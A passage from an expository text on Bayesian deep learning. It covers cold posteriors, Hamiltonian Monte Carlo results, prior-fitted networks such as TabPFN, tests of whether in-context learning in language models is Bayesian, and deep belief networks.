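With n weights, the curvature is a table of n² numbers, because a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. The standard calculation takes time proportional to n³. For a network with 25 million weights, the table would have 625 trillion entries. Antorán Cabiscol avoided the table by approximating the network with a simpler linear model and using gradient descent to draw samples from that model's posterior. He applied the method to an image network of this size, and believes he was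 the first to do so without assuming some weights were independent of each other.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The researcher chooses a simple family of distributions, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and the program looks for the member q that maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average fit to the data when the weights come from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises q for moving away from the prior. At each step, the program draws weights from q, measures the error, and uses the gradient to adjust the centre and width of every curve. (Generative models use the same kind of bound for hidden variables instead of weights.)

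This is fast, but separate curves can't represent how weights compensate for each other. Suppose two weights both have the café owner's prior, and we can estimate only their sum from the data, with a standard error of 0.1. Each weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.7, because it can rise if the other falls. The best separate curves each have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the method understates the standard deviation of both weights by a factor of about seven.

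Neal preferred sampling. He used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more efficient relative of the random walk that estimated the number of cats. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground means higher probability. The program gives the particle a random push and follows its path in many small steps, calculating the gradient over all the data at each one. It then accepts or rejects the particle's final position and starts again with a new push. Given enough time, the positions it visits are samples from the true posterior. Versions that need less computation calculate each gradient from a small batch of data, add a controlled amount of noise and skip the accept-or-reject step.

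Researchers were optimistic about these tools. *A Survey on Bayesian Deep Learning* (2016) predicted that Bayesian neural networks would help make the whole field "more and more scalable". Most research aimed to approximate the posterior more accurately or with less computation, on the assumption that the true posterior would give good predictions.

### Cold posteriors

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on two fairly small networks. One classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On both tasks, averaging over samples from the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

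They then sharpened the posterior using a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Setting T = 0.1 counts every observation ten times and also sharpens the prior. The café owner would treat her three days as thirty, and her forecast would move back up towards 97%. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this, but temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results on the photographs, and the best range for the reviews was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They list four earlier papers that sampled from cold posteriors, and in two of them the cooling was accidental.

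A poor sampler could have produced the same result, but theirs agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small artificial problem where T = 1 had to be best. The prior seemed a more likely cause. They had used a bell curve for each weight, and a network drawn at random from this prior tended to give nearly every photograph one of the same few labels, which nobody would expect before seeing any photographs. But making the bell curves wider or narrower didn't remove the effect, and in a separate test it grew stronger as networks got larger.

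If the true posterior predicts badly, approximating it more accurately is of little use. Wenzel and colleagues drew this conclusion, though they admitted that they had not found the cause of the bad predictions.

### Sixty million passes over the data

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of almost the same design, using 512 of Google's specialised AI chips (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). For the photographs, each new sample took 70,248 steps, and every step used all 40,960 training images. They kept 720 samples, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes over the data. Wenzel and colleagues had trained their ordinary network for 200 passes, so the same computation would have trained about 300,000 such networks.

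The table shows the share of test photographs that each method labelled correctly. For the last column, the researchers damaged the photographs, for instance by adding noise.

| Method | Clean photographs | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
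| Sampling with small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On clean photographs, the closest approximation anyone had made to the true posterior was clearly better than a single network, even without cooling (T = 1). On the film reviews, T = 1 gave higher accuracy than any other temperature tested.

The method most faithful to the posterior did much worse in the last column, which covers inputs that differ from the training data. People often recommend Bayesian methods for such inputs, but this one did no better than a single ordinary network and worse than every approximation that needed less compute. Cooling the posterior helped in this case.

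Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. These copies contain extra information, but the formula for the posterior counts each original image only once, so a cold posterior may partly correct this undercounting. When they reran the earlier team's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

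This can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues found the effect on film reviews without using augmentation. The two teams used different priors there, with a variance of 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that their results weren't very sensitive to the width of the prior. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that augmentation, a poor prior or curation (selecting examples with unusually clear labels) could each produce the effect alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always indicates underfitting, meaning that the uncooled average fits the data less well than it could.

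These findings don't refute Bayes' rule, which guarantees good predictions only if the prior and the model of the data are reasonable. But they do point to a serious practical problem, which is that nobody knows enough about what any particular weight in a neural network should be to write down an informed prior for it. An engineer modeling printer faults does have this kind of knowledge, such as what a loose cable does to a printer.

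Augmentation also makes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's win on clean photographs less impressive. Flipping pictures is as easy as rotating the Omniglot characters was, but Izmailov and colleagues left it out because augmentation doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. The ordinary network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation got 92.2% of the clean photographs right, more than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did without it. The comparison isn't exact, since the networks differed slightly and the ordinary one had about 9,000 more training images.

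### Seeing each example once

Language models made the question less pressing, because their developers had so much text that they often trained on each piece only once. Aitchison (2024) argues in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that this removes the problem Bayesian averaging was meant to solve.

His argument begins with overfitting, which is when a network learns accidents of its training data and becomes too confident. Without a prior, gradient descent on the café owner's three days would keep increasing w forever, because every larger value fits three sell-outs slightly better. What she really wants is a low expected error on new days,

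L(w) = −E[log p(y | x, w)]

where the average is over days drawn from the real world. She can't calculate this, because she doesn't know the true pattern of her sales. The Bayesian solution is to average the expected error over every pattern that is still plausible, weighted by its posterior probability. The forecast that makes this average as small as possible is the posterior predictive.

In a single pass over a very large data set, however, each batch is a new sample from the real world that has not influenced the current weights. Its gradient is therefore, on average, the gradient of L itself. Ordinary training already reduces the error on new examples, so it doesn't need a Bayesian substitute. This argument fails on the second pass, because the weights already depend on the examples being reused.

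Aitchison cites GPT-4 as evidence. After its initial training on text, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. He says developers rarely, if ever, use Bayesian methods in this stage of training.

The argument is persuasive about overfitting, but it shows only that the gradient points in the right direction on average, not that one pass extracts everything the data contain. After a single pass over three days of ice cream sales, averaging over the remaining possibilities could still improve the forecast. Aitchison's formal claim is about overfitting and calibration, which is narrower than his title.

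Trillions of words may also contain very little about a particular subject, such as a village mentioned only twice. Ghahramani made the same point about large hospitals, which may have little data on each patient. Single-pass training helps here because it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so the model learns to spread its probabilities when it has seen little about a subject. It can then behave much like a Bayesian reasoner without having a distribution over its weights.

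Repetition is a more direct problem, because once a model has trained on a passage, its weights are no longer independent of a later batch that contains it. A passage copied across thousands of websites appears thousands of times in a single pass over the web. Developers who run short of good text may also train on the best of it several times.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, often uses a small data set and several passes over it. Aitchison accepts that Bayesian methods can be useful when repeated passes are necessary, and he has helped to develop some for fine-tuning. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration became considerably worse after fine-tuning. But that training also rewarded the model for answers people preferred, which is a different goal from predicting text, so averaging over weights might not have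 fixed the problem.

The Bayesian method doesn't always do better than ordinary training, even when there is little data. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the number of training photographs, the posterior average held up much better than ordinary training, but it did worse when they reduced the number of film reviews. The prior has more influence when there is little data, and this one apparently didn't suit the reviews.

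Finally, the argument covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for unfamiliar kinds of questions. This limit would be a strong reason to prefer Bayesian averaging if Hamiltonian Monte Carlo hadn't done so badly on the damaged photographs.

### The defenders' replies

In 2024 Theodore Papamarkou, Aitchison and 23 other researchers published *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They argue that the field concentrates too much on accurate predictions from large image and language data sets, and neglects tasks where Bayesian methods have advantages, such as choosing which data to collect, learning continually and working with scientific data. They also suggest combining Bayesian methods with large pre-trained models. Aitchison could support this position without contradicting himself, because Bayesian methods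 can be valuable for a chemist with 200 measurements and unnecessary for a company with trillions of words.

Yuesong Shen and colleagues challenged this more directly the same year by training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using a variational method with a separate bell curve for each weight. They reported that it matched or beat Adam, the usual gradient method, with nearly the same amount of computation. This is possible because Adam already keeps a running measure of the size of each weight's gradients, and the variational method uses similar storage for the widths of its curves. So training a simple distribution over weights need not take much more computation. But even the largest version of GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4, and separate curves still don't capture how weights compensate for each other.

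Aitchison cites this work for a different reason. If a developer uses each example only once, a method that learns faster from those examples is more valuable, and ideas from Bayesian inference may help to design one. Developers could therefore train large models with a Bayesian method even if they never average the models' predictions.

Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer defend sampling in the 2026 paper *Position*. They recommend training several networks in the ordinary way, starting a sampler from each, and averaging the results. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but they say the two now take about the same time if the sampler has a good starting point. In one test, on a network with only three layers of 16 units, a single run of the sampler predicted as well as an average of 35 ordinary networks and took less time.

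They also collect results from larger models. For an image network with 11.2 million weights, sampling raised accuracy from 90% to 91% compared with an average of ordinary networks. For one with 22 million, accuracy stayed at 77%, though the probabilities improved. The largest experiment sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised a standard score for recognising unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but made the model slightly worse at predicting English text.

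Most of the computation now goes into making predictions, because every sampled network has to process every new input. This can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using one network. Sommer and Rügamer hope to compress many samples into a few, but they describe this as future work.

When critics object that nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5, defenders reply that any company able to train it could afford the storage. They are probably right, since a hundred copies of DeepSeek-V4 would take up 320 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But running a hundred copies for every question would cost about a hundred times as much, and the company could spend that money on a larger model or on letting one model reason for longer. To persuade it, defenders would have to show that averaging improves the answers more than those alternatives do at the same cost. But the experiments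 they cite compare averaging with other ways of training or averaging networks of the same size.

### What is in use

Wenzel and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that no company had publicised using a Bayesian neural network in its products. This claim was slightly too strong, since Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 paper about a Bayesian neural network for Tencent's advertising system. Six years after the claim, *Position* still describes the practical adoption of sampling as limited.

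Researchers have used Bayesian neural networks on smaller problems, such as predicting when planetary systems will break apart and diagnosing eye disease in people with diabetes. Software such as *TensorBNN* (2020) lets scientists run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on their own networks. For language models, the most practical approach is to leave the original weights fixed and keep a distribution only over a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. Sommer and Rügamer expect this to be most useful where a model has to choose between definite options, as in sorting patients by urgency, but they say its benefits for writing open-ended text are still unclear.

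## Neural networks that learn to imitate Bayesian inference

A developer can approximate the posterior predictive by averaging over many settings of the weights. Another way is to train a single ordinary network on data drawn from the prior, so that it outputs the posterior predictive directly.

### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian answer

Suppose a drawer is full of bent coins. Each coin has its own probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. Statisticians call this prior Beta(1, 1). Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it four times, records the results and puts it back. They do this 12,000 times.

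About 1,000 of his sequences will begin with heads, heads, tails. In about 600 of those, the fourth toss will be heads.

Now a network has to forecast the fourth toss from the first three. If it gives heads a probability of q, its error is −log q when the coin lands heads and −log(1 − q) when it lands tails. This is log loss, the error measure that language models are trained on. For the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, the average error is

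−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. A network that output the share of heads so far, 2/3, would have a slightly higher average error, 0.985 bits instead of 0.971.

Bayes' rule also gives 0.6. With this prior, the posterior predictive probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2), which is 3/5 here. The two answers agree because coins that are more likely to produce heads, heads, tails turn up more often among the 1,000 sequences, in proportion to their posterior probability. So the network only has to learn how often heads comes next after those three tosses to match Bayes' rule.

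The same argument works for any prior and any kind of data. If p is the posterior predictive and q is the network's forecast, then

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the uncertainty that no forecast can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when q equals p. If the drawer held mostly fair coins, with a Beta(10, 10) prior, the best forecast of another heads after heads, heads, tails would be (2 + 10) / (3 + 20), or 0.52. Nobody would have to specify the new prior for the network, because the training data would reflect it.

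Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg and Veness, set out this argument in general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They also trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten coin tosses and examined its memory. In theory, a predictor needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should leave it in the same state. The network's memory states formed almost exactly the grid of head and tail counts that this theory predicts.

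Ortega and colleagues describe the trained network as amortising the Bayesian update, which means that most of the computation is done once, during training, and each later answer takes a single quick pass through the network. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits amortised inference to earlier papers, including one from 2014 by Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman, one of the creators of Church.

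The derivation describes the best possible network, which training may not find. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that reaching it requires a network that can represent the right function and training that fully converges. Even then, the result covers only data like the training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that performance on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network happens to generalise. And because exact inference is NP-hard in general, a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic is unlikely to get every difficult case right.

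### Prior-fitted networks

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a method. Their program repeatedly draws a new artificial data set from a prior, hides some of the answers, and trains a transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. The trained network, which they called a prior-data fitted network (PFN), takes a real data set as input and predicts the missing answers without any change to its weights.

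The method requires only a program that samples from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo also requires a score for each hypothesis, which can be hard to compute. Müller and colleagues left out the part of the transformer that records the order of its inputs, so shuffling the data doesn't change the forecast. When the answer is a number, the network outputs a probability for each range of possible values.

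Müller and colleagues began with Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which the exact posterior predictive can be calculated. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they improved as it trained on more artificial data sets. When the researchers made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain too, no exact answer was available. The network still had a lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times as fast as one of them and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These speed comparisons exclude training time, so the method saves time only if people use the network many times.

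The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Each row might be a patient and each column a measurement. Deep learning had done surprisingly badly on such data, and methods based on decision trees, such as XGBoost, usually did best.

TabPFN's training tables come from random causal models. A program draws a random graph, like the engineer's printer network, chooses random rules for how each variable depends on its parents, and generates rows of data from the resulting model. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the first version was trained on millions of these data sets. Its prior also included random neural networks, so Bayesian neural networks became a source of training data.

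Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported the second version in *Nature* in January 2025. They tested it on 29 tables where the task was to choose a category and 28 where it was to predict a number, none with more than 10,000 rows. On the first kind, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had spent four hours on tuning. Later versions accept larger tables, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) sets out:

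| Version | Most rows | Most columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |

These limits come from the developers and are not strict. Scientists have adopted the method quickly. The developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists 98 published uses in health and the life sciences alone, including staging liver disease and predicting whether patients will be able to walk. The list shows popularity more than accuracy, since a company has little reason to collect its failures. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN to energetic materials, which include explosives, and notes that it takes only a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

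TabPFN's success shows that its prior is useful, but not that its forecasts match the posterior predictive for that prior, which nobody can calculate exactly for such a complicated mixture of causal models. The developers chose the prior partly by trying to imitate realistic tables, and the theory offers no guarantee for tables unlike those their program generates. One variant, Real-TabPFN, continues training on real data after training on the artificial tables.

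With a PFN, people still write down a prior, which they can inspect, but the network replaces the inference engine. A faster inference algorithm would therefore do little for TabPFN, while a better way of generating realistic data might improve it a lot. Someone assessing which probabilistic research could transfer to neural networks would have to consider work on priors and work on inference separately.

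### Examples in a prompt

A language model learns from text that its developers collect, and nobody writes a prior for it. But it can also learn from a few examples in a prompt without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, looks much like what a PFN does. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after being shown "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian".

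In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept they share. On their account, every document has a concept, such as "short biography", and a good predictor must infer it from the text so far. The model's prediction would then be a posterior predictive, with concepts as the hypotheses.

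However, a prompt made of separate examples doesn't read like ordinary text. In a biography, a person's nationality is often followed by an occupation, and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", as it could be in a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. Xie and colleagues proved that a model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transition between examples removes. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that this text included the concept, so it applies to an ideal predictor rather than any actual language model.

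They then trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It didn't rise when the training documents all had one concept or were random sequences, which supports the idea that the networks were inferring concepts. The networks also failed on concepts missing from the training data, as a Bayesian would if its prior gave those concepts zero probability.

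Two other results fit this account less well. Reordering the same four examples could change the accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the examples were independent and their order contained no information. And a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer with the same error on ordinary documents had accuracies of 81% and 85% on prompts. Log loss is an average over the training text, so training does little to correct errors on rare kinds of document, such as these prompts.

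### Beliefs inside a network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked inside a transformer for something resembling a posterior. One of their example processes outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who arrives in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, so assigns each a probability of 1/3.

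Suppose the first digit she sees is a 1. It was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and a random digit with probability 1/3, so the next digit will be random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If she then sees a 0, it is equally likely to have been the random digit or the fixed 0, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

At this point she gives the next digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, as she did before seeing any digits. But if the next digit is 0, she can be certain that a 1 will follow, whereas an observer who had seen only that 0 would give the 1 a probability of 2/3. Two observers can therefore make the same prediction about the next digit and still have different beliefs about the process.

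Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a similar process with three hidden steps and three symbols. An observer's possible beliefs about this process, drawn as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer for each input and used linear regression to find the combinations of them that best matched the correct beliefs. Plotting these combinations reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and was still clear when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the picture collapsed to a point, so the regression wasn't just reproducing whatever shape it was fitted to.

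They also used a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's internal states matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The match with beliefs appeared only when they combined the numbers from all the layers. The transformer had evidently kept information needed for later forecasts, even though its training error at each position measured only its forecast of the next symbol.

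This is the best evidence that a network trained on prediction can come to contain something like a posterior, but it doesn't show how the network calculates it. The correct belief summarizes everything in the past that matters for predicting the future, so any predictor that does well on such a process must store the same information, whatever method it uses.

### Closer comparisons

Later experiments in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested the outputs more strictly, using tasks with a known posterior and too many possibilities to memorise. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with another, and the network learns the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, five symbols remain, so the correct forecast gives each a probability of 1/5. The network trained on 100,000 of the about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes.

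Small transformers matched the uncertainty of the correct forecasts to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of similar size, which could not look back at earlier symbols, were far off. Agarwal and colleagues call this "exact" Bayesian inference, which slightly overstates the result, because in the code task the transformer still misplaced about 2.7% of the probability on average. They also suggest that transformers dominate reasoning because only they can perform every operation that such inference needs. That seems premature, since Mamba, a rival design, got 97.8% right on the memory task meant to show its weakness.

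*Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer came similarly close to the exact Bayesian answer in a statistical estimation problem. So when researchers control the prior and train a small network on plenty of samples from it, the network closely matches the Bayesian answer, as the log-loss argument implies.

General language models imitate Bayesian inference less well. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave them sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often started with skewed priors about how coins behave, but then updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the priors.

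*BayesBench* (2026) is less encouraging. It showed models up to 100 coin tosses, one at a time, asked them to predict the next, and compared their predictions with the Bayesian answer for the drawer of bent coins. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, that answer is 76/102, or about 0.75. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often went too far towards 0 or 1. A bad prior is unlikely to explain this second error, because 100 tosses should outweigh almost any sensible prior.

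The larger models may have been choosing the answer most likely to be correct, rather than estimating the coin's bias badly. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, someone who always predicts heads will be right 75% of the time, but someone who predicts heads on a random 75% of tosses will be right only 62.5% of the time. Many models have had further training that rewards correct answers, which could push them towards always naming the likelier side. Even so, anyone who used those outputs as probabilities would be misled.

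### When the training prior is too narrow

The most interesting evidence against the Bayesian account comes from a network that predicted better than its training prior should allow. To see how this could happen, suppose the drawer of coins now contains only two kinds, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Someone then adds a new coin and gets 60 heads in 100 tosses. Under the training prior, the 80% coin is 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as the 20% coin, so the Bayesian forecast is 0.8. A learner that treated every probability of heads as equally likely would forecast 61/102, or about 0.6, and would be much closer to the truth.

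In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with rules instead of coins. Each rule is a list of eight hidden numbers that turns an input into an output, with some noise. A transformer receives up to 16 examples that follow one rule and must predict the output for a new input. They trained transformers on fixed sets of rules of different sizes and compared them with two exact Bayesian predictors, one whose prior contained only the training rules and another whose prior covered all possible rules. The second is the same as ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

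With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the narrow predictor and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, it became more like ridge regression. More training made it more like the narrow predictor until the number of rules passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, after which more training made it more like ridge regression. Above that threshold, it solved new rules almost perfectly, even though a predictor that stuck to the training rules would have had a lower training error.

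So the log-loss argument's prediction was wrong here, because training didn't reach the minimum. One plausible reason is that ridge regression takes only a short calculation, while the narrow predictor has to store tens of thousands of rules. The details fit this explanation only partly. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the turning point, while making the network larger raised it, presumably because a larger network can store more rules. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft et al., 2025) later presented a model that predicts which of several strategies a network will follow at each stage of training, without using the network's weights.

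The result that Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian is non-Bayesian only relative to the training prior, since ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a broader prior. A defender of the theory could say that the transformer had learned a better prior than the one its developers gave it. But if researchers may choose the prior after seeing how the network behaves, it is very hard for any behaviour to count against the theory. The theory makes firm predictions only when researchers fix the prior in advance, and the prediction based on the training prior failed.

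The failure to match Bayesian inference was also useful, and it is what matters for general AI. A language model that could only recognise tasks from its training text would be much less capable than one that can learn new ones.

### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found a test that doesn't require knowing a model's prior. After heads, heads, tails, the correct forecast for the drawer of bent coins is 0.6. Suppose the forecaster imagines one more toss. If it is heads, which has probability 0.6, her forecast becomes 4/6, and if it is tails, it becomes 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before, because imagining data can't teach her anything about the coin.

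This is the martingale property, and it holds for every Bayesian forecaster who believes the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Falck and colleagues illustrate why it matters with the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50, and uses the completed trial to decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift as it makes up patients, the decision will depend partly on information that doesn't exist.

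Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several of OpenAI's models up to GPT-4. Given 50 real tosses of a coin, most models passed when they had to generate 25 more, although GPT-4 did not pass for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models had to generate 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short descriptions of patients. GPT-3.5's uncertainty also started out too small, then shrank more slowly than it should have as real data accumulated. The researchers conclude that they have falsified the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian.

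A model might fail the longer tests because it occasionally slips. If it has a 1% chance of slipping at each toss, it has a 22% chance of slipping at least once within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. Several models still failed.

A stronger reply is that log loss pushes a language model towards the posterior predictive for web text, where lists of ones and zeros can be code, puzzles, or people's attempts to make up random sequences. A perfect Bayesian forecaster of such text wouldn't assume that order is irrelevant, so she could fail this test too. The results still show that these models don't treat tosses as a statistician would, which is what matters for the drug company. They leave open whether the models approximate a Bayesian predictor of web text, and nobody can check that directly, because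 nobody knows the correct posterior for such text.

The models in this test are also several generations old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained further to follow instructions, and Falck and colleagues suggest this may explain why those models did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3. That would fit with how fine-tuning damaged GPT-4's calibration. The overconfidence found in *BayesBench* suggests that newer models still have the problem.

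### Teaching the Bayesian answer

If ordinary training doesn't produce good updating, developers can train for it directly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (preprint 2025, *Nature Communications* 2026). In their task, a simulated customer has hidden preferences about flights, such as caring more about price than the number of stops. In each of several rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. A Bayesian program improved steadily as it ruled out possible preferences, but most language models improved little after the first round.

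Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than fine-tuning them on what the customers actually wanted. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and online shopping products, although they hadn't been trained on either.

The teacher who makes mistakes is better than the one who is always right because the correct answers are partly noise. In the first round, nobody can know what the customer wants. The junk shop assistant's records have the same problem. After heads, heads, tails, they show 600 heads and 400 tails for the next toss, and a learner needs many of them to arrive at 0.6. A teacher who knows Bayes' rule can just say "0.6". But someone has to build the Bayesian program first, which is easy for invented customers and hard for most real conversations.

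### Matching an answer and computing it

A network can match a Bayesian answer without doing anything that resembles Bayesian inference. For the drawer of bent coins, one program might list 100 possible biases, multiply the probability of each by the likelihood of every new toss, and average the biases, weighted by their probabilities. Another might count the heads, add one, and divide by the number of tosses plus two. The second program would make practically the same forecasts without representing any hypotheses about the coin.

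*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as approximating the function from inputs to outputs that Bayes' rule would define, rather than applying the rule to a prior explicitly stored in the network. Agarwal and colleagues likewise limit their claim to that function.

Some researchers instead describe in-context learning as an algorithm that the network runs on the examples, such as a few steps of gradient descent. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) draws on both descriptions. They are often compatible, as ridge regression shows, but they can imply different predictions. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang, 2026) constructs tasks in which the noise at each moment is related to the noise at the next. On these tasks, the Bayesian predictor beats any method that only minimises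 the average error on the examples. Zhang reports that a trained network of the same type as Mamba approached the Bayesian answer faster than a simplified transformer did. This result is evidence about the function the network learned, but it does not show what steps the network uses to compute that function.

The evidence that networks match Bayesian forecasts is strong in small networks whose developers chose the prior, and mixed in language models. The evidence that they use Bayesian steps to do so is much weaker. Ortega and colleagues found a network that kept something like a count of heads and tails, which the shortcut requires. Shai and colleagues used regression to find correct beliefs inside a transformer, but this method can show only that the information is present. Researchers could test whether the network uses it by altering the numbers that encode a belief and checking whether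 later forecasts change in accordance with Bayes' rule.

The difference would show up in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a sign on the drawer says it now contains only the 20% and 80% coins. The program with the list of biases can cross out all the others, but the program that counts heads has no such list. A language model can at least read the sign, but when Gupta and colleagues told models how a coin was biased, the tosses in the prompt influenced the models more than the explicit statement did.

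## Probabilistic techniques that deep learning absorbed

It is still unclear how far ordinary training leads a neural network to take Bayesian steps. Engineers have also built such steps into networks on purpose, using techniques from probabilistic modelling, several of which were still widely used in 2026.

### Deep belief networks

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, spent years on neural networks that were also probabilistic models. In *Learning multiple layers of representation*, he wrote that backpropagation needed labelled data and did not work well in deep networks. Hinton (2005) also warned that existing algorithms would have difficulty learning a probabilistic graphical model with as many parameters as the brain has connections.

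Much of the difficulty came from explaining away. In the printer network, learning about an update made a loose cable less likely. In a network with hundreds of hidden causes for each image, evidence for one cause likewise makes the others less likely, so a program can't work out the probability of one without considering the rest.

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) avoided this problem by training one layer at a time. Each layer starts as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a row of visible units (the pixels, in the first layer) and a row of hidden units. Every unit is either on or off, and connections run only between the rows. Given the pixels, the program can therefore calculate the exact probability that each hidden unit is on, separately from the others.

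To train a layer, the program takes a real image, switches the hidden units on or off at random with those probabilities, and uses them to reconstruct the image. Then it computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. If a given pixel and hidden unit are both on in 60% of the real cases and 40% of the reconstructed ones, the program strengthens their connection in proportion to the difference, 0.2. This method, called contrastive divergence, only approximates the true gradient. Computing the true gradient would require repeating the reconstruction until the statistics stabilized.

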